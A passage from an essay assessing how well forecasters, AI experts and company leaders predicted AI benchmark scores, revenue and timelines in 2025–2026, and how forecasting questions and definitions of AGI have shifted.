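| FrontierMath score | Todd 32%, most people lower | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd 23%, all three groups lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
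| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good assumption would have been that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

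Counting delays in years makes the leaders look better than it should. An event that takes 18 months instead of six is only a year late, but it has taken three times as long as forecast. If delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, something a leader expects in three years could take nine. Anthropic's expectation of powerful AI by early 2027 will be a useful test case. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this happening at about 6%.

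AI's progress in maths surprised nearly everyone. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted advances of this kind in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

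Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. On a steady trend, he writes, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

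There are several reasons to discount Todd's verdict somewhat. He chose the forecasts himself and has argued publicly that AGI may well arrive by 2030. Most of the questions in the table concern maths and programming, where progress has been fastest, so they don't count as four independent successes for the short-timeline camp. He also mentions that he and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth, a result that a long-timeline sceptic would have emphasised.

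One of the comparisons also mixes two versions of FrontierMath. Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026, which raised scores, so the 94% from September probably isn't on the version that forecasters had in mind in August 2025. His conclusion still holds, because the best score had already passed his forecast by the end of 2025.

A different set of forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked for scores at the end of 2025:

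| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but they underestimated the companies' revenue by about half. So "Almost everyone underestimated it" is too strong a summary of 2025, though it fits 2026 better.

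### When the question changes

A group's forecast can change even if none of its members change their minds. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while models were improving quickly. Some of that could be due to time passing. New forecasters may also have joined, and the question requires a single system to pass a fixed list of tests, so people may doubt that any developer will bother to attempt all of them. The change is evidence that the crowd doesn't always move towards shorter timelines, but it's weak evidence about what its members now believe about AGI.

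The AI Futures Project changed the question it was forecasting in August 2026. Its members had not agreed on whether their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, so they decided that future forecasts would assume development went as fast as was technically feasible. The new question is clearer and the group announced the change, but the forecasts are now harder to refute. If governments slow development and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the group can correctly say that its condition wasn't met. To limit that excuse, its members could publish a second forecast that includes the chance of a slowdown, or say in advance how large a slowdown would have to be to count.

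It is harder to find a sceptic who has clearly changed a definition to escape a result, because arguments about moving goalposts usually compare definitions from different people. The bear case guards against the charge with a footnote telling readers who already call existing models AGI to replace the term with "autonomous AI" or "transformative AI", so that the prediction stays the same if the meaning of AGI drifts.
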